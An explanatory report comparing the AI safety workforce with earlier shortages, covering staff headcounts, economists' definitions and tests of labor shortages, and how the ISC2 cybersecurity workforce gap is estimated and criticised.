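# Workforce shortages in cybersecurity and other fields as precedents for AI safety

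## Why compare AI safety with older workforce shortages?

AI safety is the work of identifying and preventing harm that artificial intelligence systems could do. People who use the term mostly mean the gravest harms: a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, escapes human control, or helps someone build a weapon. Technical staff train models to behave as intended, look inside them for the causes of their behavior, and test what new models can do before release. Non-technical staff write policy, advise governments, draft standards, or campaign.

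For a comparison with other workforces, the line between research and operational work matters more. Research deals with questions that nobody can yet answer, such as how to tell whether a model that behaves well under test would also behave well unobserved. Operational work is work whose tasks and standards of success people understand well enough to teach and to check. Running an established set of tests on each new model is operational, and so is reviewing accounts for signs of misuse. (AI safety organizations themselves use "operations" for payroll, contracts and events, which is a different matter.)

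The largest AI companies make a similar distinction. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described research roles, in which people try out new ideas, and implementation roles, in which people build those ideas into products. An implementer who makes a model give fewer harmful answers must do so without making it worse at coding or following instructions. That takes judgment, so implementation is not purely operational either, and many jobs will involve both kinds of work.

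### The size of the field

In the most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, an analyst estimated that the AI safety workforce was about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The same analyst's 2022 estimate was about 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical. If both estimates are accurate, the field grew to 2.75 times its size in three years, or about 40% a year.

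The compiler searched the web with the help of an AI research assistant and listed about 70 technical organizations and 45 to 50 non-technical ones. The compiler then estimated the staff of each technical organization by judgment, after checking its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. Two versions of the list give 620 and 604 active technical staff, which suggests that the last digits are not reliable.

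The total counts the staff of organizations known for AI safety. It omits academics who do the same work under another label, researchers who do it part-time, and some Chinese institutes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, is listed with 10 people, though one of its members counted about 18. The total also overcounts some organizations. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25 people, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced systems. Critics of the list expected the omissions to outweigh the excess, and they are probably right, because the count misses academics who don't work at a safety organization.

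The figures for companies are the least reliable. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A March 2026 column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, published in India by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives much higher ones. When the companies declined to give Olson their numbers, she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from public sources. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together, out of more than 11,000 employees, and 119 at Anthropic alone. It counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low, though none of them offered a better one. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all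 its key teams. Some of the threefold difference between the two figures for Anthropic may reflect hiring in the months between them, but most of it is probably due to different definitions of safety staff.

Growth is harder to estimate than size. The 2025 list's growth curve, which goes back to 2010, is based on the assumption that every organization always had its present staff. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in the year it was founded. This inflates the early numbers, so the resulting growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff is probably too low. The increase from 400 to 1,100 probably overstates growth, because the later list includes organizations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier one. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of 20% to 40% annual growth in recent years.

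As of spring 2026 nobody had published a reliable headcount for that year, but the indirect evidence all suggests growth. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Because the conferences also tripled in size, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to nearly 1,300, far faster than any estimate of staff growth. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of staff numbers, however, because researchers who mainly work on other subjects can also write papers on safety. Demand has risen as well. LinkedIn's chief executive said in autumn 2026 that vacancies related to AI safety had grown by 91% in twelve months, according to *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA. The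 report's examples include policy analysts who work on child protection, so it covers a broader group than the 2025 headcount. A vacancy also shows only that an employer wants to hire.

### Many applicants and unfilled posts

Many people want to work in AI safety. Fellowships, the usual way for researchers to enter the field, were on course to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the entire workforce counted in 2025. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet employers say they cannot find staff. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the abilities and risks of new models, had 35 employees in the summer of 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow several times over but could not find enough suitable people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*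 (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

The interviews by MATS Research suggest how both things can be true. An experienced researcher can guide only a few beginners before the quality of the guidance drops. A field's supervision capacity is the number of newcomers its experienced staff can train without neglecting their own work. Organizations with no spare capacity hire people who need little guidance and turn away beginners who might have reached that level in a few years. The evidence is a synthesis of impressions from a small group of interviewees, and MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains beginners. But the mechanism is plausible, and any field where newcomers learn on the job from experienced colleagues can run into it when it tries to grow quickly.

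The main reason to look at older fields is that several of them tried to multiply a small group of specialists within a few years, under pressure from a war, an epidemic or a rival power, and left records of what happened. The useful comparisons are where the new people came from, who taught them, how long it took and how many stayed. Headcounts alone would teach little, because one can find a precedent for almost any number, from Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone, to the Apollo program, which employed some 400,000 people at its height.

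### Terms

A *shortage* exists when, at the going rate of pay, employers want to fill more posts than there are qualified people willing to take them. METR's vacancies look like an example, but an employer's report of a shortage does not prove that one exists, and economists have stricter tests.

A *workforce gap* is a survey estimate of the number of staff organizations say they need minus the number available, whether or not the posts are funded. If a bank's head of security says she needs ten analysts and has six, the gap is four, even if her budget would pay for only one more.

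A *skills gap* is a lack of particular abilities among staff or applicants, rather than a lack of people. For example, MATS Research's interviewees had met technically strong candidates for policy work who did not know which government agencies exist or how officials make rules.

The *training lag* is the time from when someone is recruited to when they first work unsupervised. If a trainee joins a control tower in 2026 and first directs traffic alone in 2029, the lag is three years.

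*Attrition* is the loss of applicants, trainees or staff who fail, resign, retire or transfer. If 30 trainees in a class of 100 fail and another 10 resign, attrition is 40 trainees.

*Net growth* is new hires minus all losses over the same period. An agency that hires 1,000 people in a year and loses 900 has grown by 100.

*Reallocation* means filling jobs with people who already have training in the same or a related field. AI companies do this when they fill implementation roles with engineers they already employ.

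Reallocating existing workers could avoid most of the training lag. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for IT consultancy employees capable of machine-learning research. They identified 403 firms with nearly 3.3 million employees, scored samples of LinkedIn résumés, and estimated that about 1,100 of those employees would qualify. The 80% interval is wide (252 to 3,165), but the middle estimate exceeds the whole technical AI safety workforce of 2025.

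They also tested some firms directly. They approached 97, more than half of them from outside the list of consultancies, and eight did a three-day programming task from safety research. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation. Eight volunteers are weak evidence about 403 firms, and a résumé is a poor guide to ability. In the trials, even highly competent firms preferred that an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, set the direction and specify the results. This may be the observation that matters most for AI safety, which is already short of such people.

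### The cases and how to judge them

The table lists the precedents roughly by date. In the table, "surge staffing" means rapid temporary hiring or reassignment to meet an emergency.

| Field | Trigger | Kind of work | Main source of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Fear of a German atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Research, engineering and industrial production | Reallocation from universities and industry |
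| Epidemic Intelligence Service | Fear of biological attack during the Korean War, 1951 | Investigation of outbreaks in the field | Two-year apprenticeships, at first mainly for young doctors |
| Physics after Sputnik | The Soviet satellite of October 1957 | Research and teaching | Graduate schools that grew on federal money |
| Air traffic control | Mass dismissal of strikers in 1981; later, retirements | Operational, under strict rules | A central academy, then training on the job |
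| Intelligence agencies | The attacks of September 11, 2001 | Analysis, languages and covert operations | Hiring drives and contractors |
| Nuclear regulation | Retirements and an expected wave of reactor applications in the 2000s | Technical review against written requirements | Experienced engineers and new graduates |
| Cybersecurity | The spread of networked computers and of attacks on them | Mostly operational, against opponents who adapt | IT staff, degree courses and certificates |
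| COVID-19 response | The pandemic of 2020 | Contact tracing, testing and care | Surge staffing |

The same four measures apply to every case. *Speed* is the time from the decision to expand until the new people do useful work unsupervised. Counting only to the date when an agency announces its recruits would leave out the training lag. *Numbers* means net growth, because gross hiring can be high even when the workforce isn't growing. *Competence* is whether the newcomers could do the job, judged by a test applied at the time, such as an examination, a certification or a weapon that worked. *What remained* means the people, institutions and knowledge still in place after the emergency or the money ended.

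An expansion can do well on one of these and badly on another. A short course for temporary staff produces workers quickly, but they are less competent and the gains may not last. An apprenticeship may take longer but produce more competent workers and more lasting gains. Competence is the hardest of these to apply to AI safety, because much of the field is preparadigmatic, meaning that it has not yet agreed on its central problems, methods or standards of success. No examiner can certify that a newcomer does good work where experts disagree about what good work is, which may limit how far the older lessons apply to research.

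The sample is also limited because nearly all the cases are American. They took place under American arrangements for federal pay, security clearance and university funding, and some used powers that no AI safety organization has, such as military conscription. AI safety is less tied to one country. The largest technical employer in the 2025 count was the British government's AI Security Institute, with about 50 staff.

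The eight cases were chosen partly because good records of them exist, and some kinds of cases are better recorded than others. Official historians wrote up the Manhattan Project because it produced a bomb, and auditors write about air traffic control because staffing problems there delay flights. An expansion that ended quietly, with a canceled budget and a few dozen people back in their old jobs, is much less likely to have been documented. The cases are also not independent, since physicists who had worked on the bomb went on to teach and advise during the Sputnik expansion. The share of successes among the eight is therefore not a sound estimate of AI safety's odds. A well-documented case can show that something is possible, or how a plan went wrong step by step, but estimating how often either happens requires a larger and less selective sample.

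## How can economists tell whether a shortage is real?

Whether METR's difficulty in finding staff amounts to a shortage depends on what "shortage" means. In *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, Folk (1968) counted eight meanings in the American debate over technical staff, among them unfilled vacancies, rising salaries, gloomy forecasts and a lack of exceptionally able people. METR's complaint may be closest to the last.

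Much of the confusion about shortages comes from mixing up need and demand. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, gave the example of a country that decides it should have 10% more engineers than a hostile power. They declined to study shortages of that kind because nobody agreed on how many engineers the country ought to have. The claim that the world needs ten times as many AI safety researchers is also about need. It may be right, but labor statistics can't confirm it because they record only the work that somebody will pay for. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) points out that unmet demand pushes up pay, which attracts more people, whereas unmet need attracts nobody until someone creates attractive jobs.

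### Three definitions

Blank and Stigler say a shortage exists when the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries. Employers then compete for staff, and pay in the occupation rises relative to pay elsewhere. Blank and Stigler compared engineers' salaries with other earnings from 1929 to 1954 and found that engineers' pay relative to the average employee's was about a third lower in the early 1950s than in 1929. Salaries picked up after the Korean War began in 1950, and by 1955 starting salaries for engineering graduates had risen 38.9%, against 31.8% for average earnings in manufacturing. But starting salaries for graduates in all fields had risen 39.2%, so engineers' starting pay had not risen relative to other graduates'. They concluded that there was no evidence of a substantial shortage.

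Critics thought Blank and Stigler had looked at the wrong years. As Folk recounts, Kenneth Arrow and William Capron objected that complaints about a lack of engineers began only after the Korean War, so the evidence that mattered was the recent rise in pay, which Blank and Stigler had treated as a minor interruption of a long decline. W. Lee Hansen added two more years of data and found a shortage by Blank and Stigler's own definition. Folk's later figures supported Hansen, showing that engineers' pay had risen relative to that of all employees from 1953 into the 1960s, though not clearly relative to that of other professions. Whether relative pay indicates a shortage therefore depends heavily on the period and the comparison group.

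Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, defined a shortage differently. In a dynamic shortage, vacancies persist because demand keeps rising faster than pay and supply adjust. Employers raise pay, but by the time it reaches the level that would have filled last year's vacancies, they want even more people. Folk attributes the delay partly to employers not knowing the correct salary and to company policies that often set a maximum. According to Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, Arrow and Capron concluded that very rapid growth in demand had caused a real shortage of engineers and scientists in the 1950s and slow adjustment had helped prolong it.

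Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, counted any sustained excess of demand over supply as a shortage, whatever its cause. Every healthy labor market has some vacancies because hiring takes time, so an analyst has to look for more vacancies than normal that also last longer than normal. They admitted that no precise line separates a shortage from a tight market. They studied four occupations with earlier reports of shortages (home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers) and found no current shortage in any of them. The severe recession at the time probably explains much of that result. Pharmacists had been scarce a few years before, when grocery stores were opening pharmacies and existing pharmacies were extending their hours. As pay rose and posts became harder to fill, employers reduced their demand.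 A shortage can end this way even if too few new people arrive to fill the original posts.

### The arithmetic of a dynamic shortage

*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) works out the mathematics of a dynamic shortage for many connected occupations. For a single occupation, the result takes only a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that at any given level of pay, employers want *a* more posts each year. A pay rise of $1,000 closes *s* posts of the gap between demand and supply, partly by attracting workers and partly by leading employers to give up some posts. For each unfilled post, employers raise pay by *k* thousand dollars a year. If there are *G* unfilled posts, pay rises by *k* × *G* thousand dollars a year, and those raises close *s* × *k* × *G* posts. Over a year the gap therefore changes at the rate

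*a* − (*s* × *k* × *G*).

While *G* is small, demand adds posts faster than raises close them, so the gap widens. A wider gap brings bigger raises. Eventually the raises close as many posts each year as demand adds, and the gap stops growing. At that point *s* × *k* × *G* equals *a*, which gives

*G* = *a* / (*k* × *s*).

Pay then rises by *k* × *G*, or *a*/*s*, thousand dollars a year.

If *a* = 100, *s* = 50 and *k* = 0.01, the gap settles at 100 / (0.01 × 50) = 200 unfilled posts, and pay rises by 0.01 × 200 = 2 thousand dollars a year. Each year's raise reduces the gap by 100 posts, but growth in demand adds another 100. A single extra raise of $4,000 would close the gap, but if employers follow this rule, pay stays that amount, or two years of raises, below the level needed.

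Halving *k* to 0.005 means that employers respond half as strongly to each vacancy. The gap doubles to 400 posts, but pay still ends up rising by $2,000 a year because *k* does not appear in *a*/*s*. Economists therefore cannot tell the size of a shortage from pay growth alone. The table shows both cases, starting with no unfilled posts.

| Time since demand began to rise | Gap if *k* = 0.01 | Yearly rate of pay rise | Gap if *k* = 0.005 | Yearly rate of pay rise |
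|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79 posts | $790 | 88 posts | $440 |
| 2 years | 126 posts | $1,260 | 157 posts | $790 |
| 5 years | 184 posts | $1,840 | 285 posts | $1,430 |
| Long run | 200 posts | $2,000 | 400 posts | $2,000 |

In the early years, the occupation whose employers are slower to raise pay has the larger gap but the smaller raises, so ranking the two shortages by pay growth would put them in the wrong order. If a law or a pay scale fixes salaries, *k* is zero, and the gap grows by 100 posts every year while pay stays the same.

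In Arrow's general version, when employers can substitute one kind of specialist for another, rising demand for one raises the pay of both, even if demand for the other has not grown. If the pay of AI safety researchers rose in step with that of other machine-learning researchers, using the latter as the comparison group would show no relative increase, though both groups might be scarce.

The algebra treats *s* as fixed, which leaves out the training lag. A raise this year may attract students who graduate four years from now, so *s* starts small and grows. If those graduates arrive after demand has slowed, a shortage can turn into a surplus, as economists' boom-and-bust models predict.

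### Five practical tests

No statistical agency publishes *a*, *s* or *k*, so economists look for indirect signs. Barnow and colleagues consider a rise in the number and duration of vacancies the best sign, but found that the United States had no such figures for most occupations. The official categories are also too broad. They put all computer programmers in one occupation, while an employer may want only those who know a particular programming language. LinkedIn's count of AI safety vacancies is also too broad, since it includes child-protection policy analysts.

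Relative pay is easier to measure. Folk (1966), in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists*, recommended using starting salaries because newcomers move easily between employers and firms must compete for them. But pay caps can hide a shortage completely. In the 1950s and 1960s, public schools in the United States had uniform salary schedules and couldn't pay mathematics teachers more than others. They lost mathematicians to better-paid work, and untrained teachers took over a substantial part of high school mathematics, but teachers' salaries would not have shown the problem. An employer who pays below the going rate may still fill most posts, but with weaker candidates. Folk suspected that low federal pay had similarly reduced the quality of government scientists, though he had no proof.

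Vacancy duration is a more direct test. If funded posts at normal pay stay open much longer than they used to, qualified people are probably scarce. The test fails when employers advertise posts they will not fund. For instance, a firm might collect applications for a contract it hasn't won, and leave the advertisement up for months however many good candidates apply. Employers may also advertise because they can't raise pay. In the 1950s, the US Air Force had the right to review its contractors' salaries. Blank and Stigler saw no evidence that it did so vigorously, but noted that even a little review could explain the boom in job advertisements for engineers, if nobody reviewed the advertising as well.

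Vacancy counts can also be too low. Köllő and colleagues found that more than 80% of Hungarian industrial companies complained of a labor shortage, while reported vacancies came to barely 2%. They argue that many firms never create a post if they don't expect to find anyone good enough to fill it. An AI safety organization that puts off starting a new team because it has nobody to lead it would report no vacancies.

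High unemployment among qualified people is evidence against a shortage. Butz and colleagues found that in the 1990s, unemployment generally rose or leveled off among chemists and recent doctoral graduates in mathematics and biomedicine, while the overall American rate fell substantially. People with doctorates also earned less than physicians, lawyers and others with professional degrees. The researchers found no sign of unmet demand in either comparison, though their earnings figures covered doctorates in all fields and only one period.

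Unemployment can be a misleading test during a recession. *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, September 1958) observed that some engineers had lost their jobs in the downturn, amid many warnings about a national shortage of scientists and engineers. Their unemployment was evidence only about demand that year, not over the next decade. Low unemployment can also mislead, because an engineer who can't find engineering work and sells insurance instead counts as employed.

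Long hours are another sign. Barnow and colleagues include overtime among the responses they would expect to a shortage, because employers can increase it quickly and reverse it easily. But a dominant employer can also cause long hours by holding down pay. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 specialists at $100,000 each and must offer $101,000 to attract one more. If everyone has to receive the same salary, hiring that specialist costs $201,000, which is the $101,000 salary plus a $1,000 raise for each of the other 100. Even if the extra work is worth $150,000, the laboratory does better to leave the post empty and ask its existing staff to stay late, although a qualified person would take the job for $101,000.

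Economists call this kind of market power monopsony. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* reports the economist Katharine Abraham's suggestion that monopsony may explain some hiring difficulties. Blank and Stigler dismissed it for engineers because the largest private employer had only about 2% of them. AI safety is more concentrated, with the largest technical employer in the 2025 headcount having about 8% of the technical staff. That share is far from dominance, but one or two companies could dominate a narrow specialty.

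Employers who can't find staff may also relax their hiring standards. Research summarized by Equitable Growth found that higher unemployment explained up to a quarter of the increase in American job requirements between 2007 and 2010, and that employers lowered some requirements again as the economy recovered. Licensing can prevent this. A hospital, for example, can't hire an unlicensed pharmacist. Barnow and colleagues found professions raising their entry requirements while staff were hard to find. Pharmacists had begun to require a doctorate, and the physical therapists' association wanted to do the same. AI safety has no license, but limited supervision capacity can also stop employers from lowering their standards, so high standards there would be consistent with a real shortage of experienced people.

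Because each test fails for a different reason, several tests that agree are stronger evidence than any one alone. Barnow and colleagues saw no simple way to combine the signs into one number. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee, which advises on which occupations should be open to foreign workers, uses 14 measures of vacancies, pay and employment.

### Cappelli's case against skills-shortage claims

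Survey estimates, such as the cybersecurity workforce gap, rely on employers' answers instead of these tests. *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages and Skill Mismatches* (Cappelli, 2014) reviewed many such reports on the American workforce and found very little evidence for their claims. Many of the reports' publishers also stood to gain from the policies they recommended, such as more immigration of skilled workers.

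Some shortage figures are hard to believe. In surveys by the staffing firm Manpower, the share of US employers with difficulty filling jobs rose from 14% in 2010 to 52% in 2011, although the labor market had barely changed. General laborer was among the ten hardest jobs to fill, even though unemployment was high. Almost 20% of the employers said that applicants would not accept the pay on offer, but only 5% planned to raise it. In a report for American manufacturers, the consultancy Deloitte claimed that 600,000 good jobs were unfilled for lack of qualified applicants, but the government counted only 220,000 manufacturing vacancies in total that year.

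Cappelli thinks employers cause much of their difficulty hiring. Firms used to hire people for general ability and train them, but now many expect candidates to be ready for the job. In the Manpower survey, 31% of employers complained that applicants lacked experience. Better schools can't supply experience, because people gain it only after someone hires them.

The best argument for a real shortage is that the pay gap between American college and high school graduates widened after 1980, even though the supply of college graduates was growing. Many economists concluded that new technology had raised the demand for skill. Cappelli replies that the decline of unions held down the pay of less educated workers, which widened the gap without any change in demand for graduates. He also notes that the college pay premium fell from 69% to 63% between 2008 and 2011, when complaints about skills were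 increasing. That fall weakens the claim of a general shortage in those years, but it doesn't refute the earlier evidence that demand for skill had grown.

Another dispute concerned engineers and computer specialists. Hal Salzman and colleagues reported for the Economic Policy Institute that about half of new engineering graduates did not take engineering jobs, and that about 30% of those graduates said none was available. In a rebuttal for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, Atkinson and Stewart argued that the institute wanted higher pay for technology workers, while they themselves wanted faster economic growth. Cappelli points out that unions help fund the institute and technology employers fund the foundation. Those interests are a reason to check both sides' figures, but they do not show which side is right.

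Cappelli also reports some evidence against his position. After the recession of 2008–09, American employers made fewer hires per vacancy than expected given the level of unemployment. A lack of suitable applicants could explain this, but he finds weak recruiting more plausible because growing firms with many openings filled their vacancies more readily than other firms did.

Köllő and colleagues agree that firms that complain about shortages often pay less than the market rate. They cite a Russian study in which these firms were also less efficient than average and did not respond by raising pay or providing more training. But they think some complaints reflect a real obstacle, because even higher pay may not produce enough good candidates within a reasonable time.

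Cappelli's evidence covers a whole national workforce, and much of it comes from a deep slump, so it can't rule out a shortage in a specialty of a thousand people. It does show that employers' complaints alone are weak evidence of a shortage. Unlike the firms he criticizes, METR offers very high pay. But high pay doesn't show that pay is rising, and comparable engineers at AI companies may earn as much or more.

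### When money meets a fixed supply

If a shortage is real and new people take years to train, extra money may mostly raise the pay of people already in the field. For example, if 1,000 physicists earn $100,000 each and no others are available this year, employers can't hire more when a government adds $10 million to their salary budgets. Instead, they bid against one another until each physicist earns $110,000. The amount of research stays about the same, although it grows by 10% when measured in dollars.

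In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) looked for this effect in American survey data on scientists' pay. Most research and development spending goes on salaries, and the supply of researchers responds little to pay. Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignored these increases could therefore overstate how effective research policy is by 30% to 50%. Firms without federal money also had to pay the higher salaries, so Goolsbee inferred that public funding directly crowded out some private research.

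ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) disputes the idea of crowding out. It cites Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson's review of more than 60 articles. They found a convincing case for high returns to public science in the life sciences and knew of no systematic quantitative study that had found a negative impact. It also cites a World Bank working paper in which government funding increased total investment in research. These findings don't contradict Goolsbee's result on pay. Public research can earn a high return even if some of the money goes to higher salaries, and higher salaries may account for part of a rise in total investment. The inference about crowding out is less certain, because public discoveries can give firms a reason to do more research.

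Supply may also be less fixed than it looks. Blank and Stigler noted that new engineers made up less than 5% of the profession each year, and that the number of graduates depended on choices students had made three or four years earlier. Yet forecasters at the Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated how fast the profession could grow. In 1949 they predicted 450,000 engineers for 1960, but the 1950 census already found about 475,000 on a comparable basis. A major error was undercounting people who became engineers without an engineering degree.

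The same distinction applies to AI safety funding. Organizations funded to do implementation work could hire from the many capable engineers outside the field, such as the consultancy staff whom Schons and colleagues identified. If funders give more to organizations that all want the same few senior researchers, much of the money will probably go to raising those researchers' salaries, at least until more people gain the necessary experience.

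### A checklist

Anyone who hears that a field has a shortage can ask these questions in order:

1. Who will pay for the missing staff? Count only posts with money behind them. If most have none, training more people will produce unemployed specialists.
2. How narrow is the job? Define it so that most people in the group could do one another's work. A surplus of beginners can exist beside a shortage of experienced researchers.
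3. Can pay rise? Look for pay scales, grant rules and dominant employers. If any of them holds pay down, flat salaries are not evidence against a shortage.
4. Has pay risen relative to other work over several years? Use starting salaries where possible, and compare them with pay both in neighboring jobs and further afield. Where employers are free to raise pay and haven't, doubt the shortage.
5. How long do funded posts stay open, and why do suitable candidates refuse them? If most refuse because of the salary, a higher offer is the obvious next experiment.
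6. What else have employers tried? Look for overtime, lower entry requirements, training and redesigned jobs, and check whether a license or a lack of supervisors prevents any of them.
7. Where are the qualified people now? If they are unemployed or doing similar work elsewhere, employers may be able to recruit them within months. If they don't yet exist, the training lag sets the earliest date for relief.
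8. How many more people would an extra $1,000 of pay bring in this year, and how many in five years? If the first number is close to zero, spend on training and supervision as well as salaries, and check that demand will still be there when the trainees finish.

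## What does the cybersecurity workforce gap measure?

In October 2024, ISC2 reported a worldwide cybersecurity workforce gap of 4,763,963 people, at a time when about 5.5 million people worked in the field. ISC2 is an American nonprofit that sells security certifications and surveys the profession every year. According to its *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), the gap includes unfunded positions and is not an estimate of job openings.

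People who quote the figure often leave out that caveat. NIST's *Cybersecurity Workforce Demand* (2025), a one-page summary from the American standards agency, describes the figure as a "global shortage of cybersecurity professionals" beside a count of American job openings.

### How ISC2 built the estimate

Nobody keeps a world register of security staff, so ISC2 starts with the United States, where the data are best.

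1. Respondents say how many security staff their organizations employ. ISC2 combines the answers with government counts of businesses in each size class. If firms with 500 to 999 employees had four security staff on average, for example, and there were 10,000 such firms, they would employ 40,000.
2. ISC2 makes further American estimates by adjusting outside figures, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics count of security analysts, and by projecting its own earlier results forward.
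3. The American result becomes the baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable independent estimate. Business data for those countries come mainly from the OECD.
4. A similar mix of methods, together with what respondents say about shortages on their teams, produces the gap.

The formula for the gap is

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it).

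Suppose a country's organizations want 150,000 security staff and employ 100,000. If 12,000 people will enter the field during the year and 5,000 will leave, the gap is the 50,000 unfilled positions minus the net gain of 7,000 people, or 43,000.

ISC2 calls the method proprietary and does not say how much weight each estimate gets. Because outsiders cannot replicate ISC2's figures, the *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) used them only as a point of comparison. RTI International wrote that report under contract for NCSES, a statistics center in the US National Science Foundation.

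The published details suggest several reasons to doubt the estimate. Only about half of the 15,852 respondents in 2024 made or shared final hiring decisions. An overworked analyst may know better than the finance director how much work goes undone, but doesn't have to weigh another hire against other uses of the money. About 6% of respondents, or some 950 people, worked alone or in organizations with fewer than 20 people, a group that includes most of the world's businesses. Few small firms have anyone qualified to answer a security survey, so unless ISC2 corrects for this, multiplying these respondents' answers by the number of small firms will give too high a total.

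The survey also covers many people for whom security is only part of their job. About a third of respondents spent less than half their week on security work, and only 19% spent their whole week on it. ISC2's figures are therefore not comparable with the AI safety headcount, which is in full-time equivalents.

The widely quoted total need of 10.2 million is the sum of the workforce and the gap, but the two figures cover different countries. ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce because it lacked reliable data. The total therefore omits everyone already doing security work in the world's two most populous countries, and the gap looks too large relative to the workforce.

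### Why the series stopped

ISC2 put the gap at nearly 3 million in 2018, about 4 million in 2023 and 4.8 million in 2024. Each year's estimate partly extends earlier ones, so these are not independent measurements.

Between 2023 and 2024 the estimated workforce grew by 0.1% and the gap by 19.1%, so the gap widened almost entirely because stated need rose. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that ISC2 estimated total need at 9.5 million in 2023, about 700,000 below the 2024 figure. Yet the share of respondents reporting cuts to security budgets rose from 30% to 37%, and 25% reported layoffs in their security departments. Respondents named a lack of budget as the main cause of shortages in 2024, whereas in 2023 they had named a lack of suitable candidates.

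ISC2's workforce gap can widen when funded demand for workers falls, which an economist would say eases a shortage. If a firm says it needs ten analysts, employs eight and then lays off two, its shortfall rises from two to four, even though two more analysts are now looking for work.

The next edition, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), had a record 16,029 respondents but no estimate of the gap. ISC2 said it left the estimate out because respondents in 2024 and 2025 had put the need for critical skills above the need for more people. That doesn't explain why it waited until 2025, because it published an estimate in 2024 even though 64% of that year's respondents thought a skills gap could do more harm than a staffing shortage. In a separate article, ISC2 (2025) described the old measure as the "perceived" number of additional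 people needed, a more cautious description than most users of the figure gave.

The 2025 survey contains better evidence about funded demand than the gap did. In it, 33% of respondents said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 29% said they could not afford to hire people with the skills they needed. Asked what caused their skills shortages, about as many said they could not find the right people (30%) as said they had no budget to hire enough of them (29%). The share who thought their staffing was about right rose from 30% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, but some of that rise may reflect a different mix of respondents, since the share of Americans in the sample fell from 46% to 34%.

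ISC2 does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by mid-October, but one may still follow, since the 2025 edition came out in December. Its other 2026 surveys covered narrower subjects. For example, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 people about the effect of AI on security jobs.

### Counting job advertisements

CyberSeek, a website run by NIST, the trade association CompTIA and the data firm Lightcast, counts online job advertisements in the United States. An advertisement is better evidence of funded demand than a survey answer, because the employer has at least taken a step toward hiring.

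CyberSeek found 663,434 cybersecurity job listings in the United States in the year to April 2023 and estimated a shortage of 466,225 workers, according to WRAL TechWire. CompTIA's *Cybersecurity career opportunities outpace supply, new CyberSeek data reveals* (2024) reported a shortfall of 225,200 a year later. CyberSeek's American shortfall halved at about the time ISC2's worldwide gap grew by a fifth. Geography could explain some of the difference. Budget cuts also affect the two measures differently, because they reduce the job advertising that CyberSeek counts but not the stated need that ISC2 measures.

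Listings then recovered. CyberSeek's *Empowering Careers in Cybersecurity* counts 514,359 over the year from May 2024 to April 2025, but far fewer were open at any one time. If each stayed up for six weeks, about 59,000 would have been open on an average day. In February 2024 NCSES searched for "cyber security" and got 54,584 results on LinkedIn and 13,701 on Indeed. Even so, its report wrongly lists both CyberSeek's yearly count and ISC2's gap as "unfilled positions".

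Duplicate advertisements also inflate the totals. An employer may advertise one job on several sites, or list one remote job in a dozen cities to attract local candidates. CyberSN, a staffing firm, removes duplicates and sorts advertisements by the work they describe. Its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) gives totals of 338,138 advertisements for 2024 and 392,356 for 2025, well below CyberSeek's total for an overlapping period. CyberSN and CyberSeek also define security jobs differently, so duplicates probably explain only part of the difference.

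Estimates of the workforce's size depend even more on definitions. According to NCSES, the United States had 164,000 cybersecurity workers in 2022 if only information security analysts count, and as many as 3,492,000 if everyone in nine related occupations, such as database and network administrators, is included. For 2023, CyberSeek estimated 1.18 million and ISC2 estimated 1.34 million. Because the definitions are so loose, an employer can create a cybersecurity vacancy by relabeling an old one. If a hospital loses its network administrator and adds "monitor for intrusions" to the job advertisement, the count of security jobs may rise by one, although the hospital employs no more people than before.

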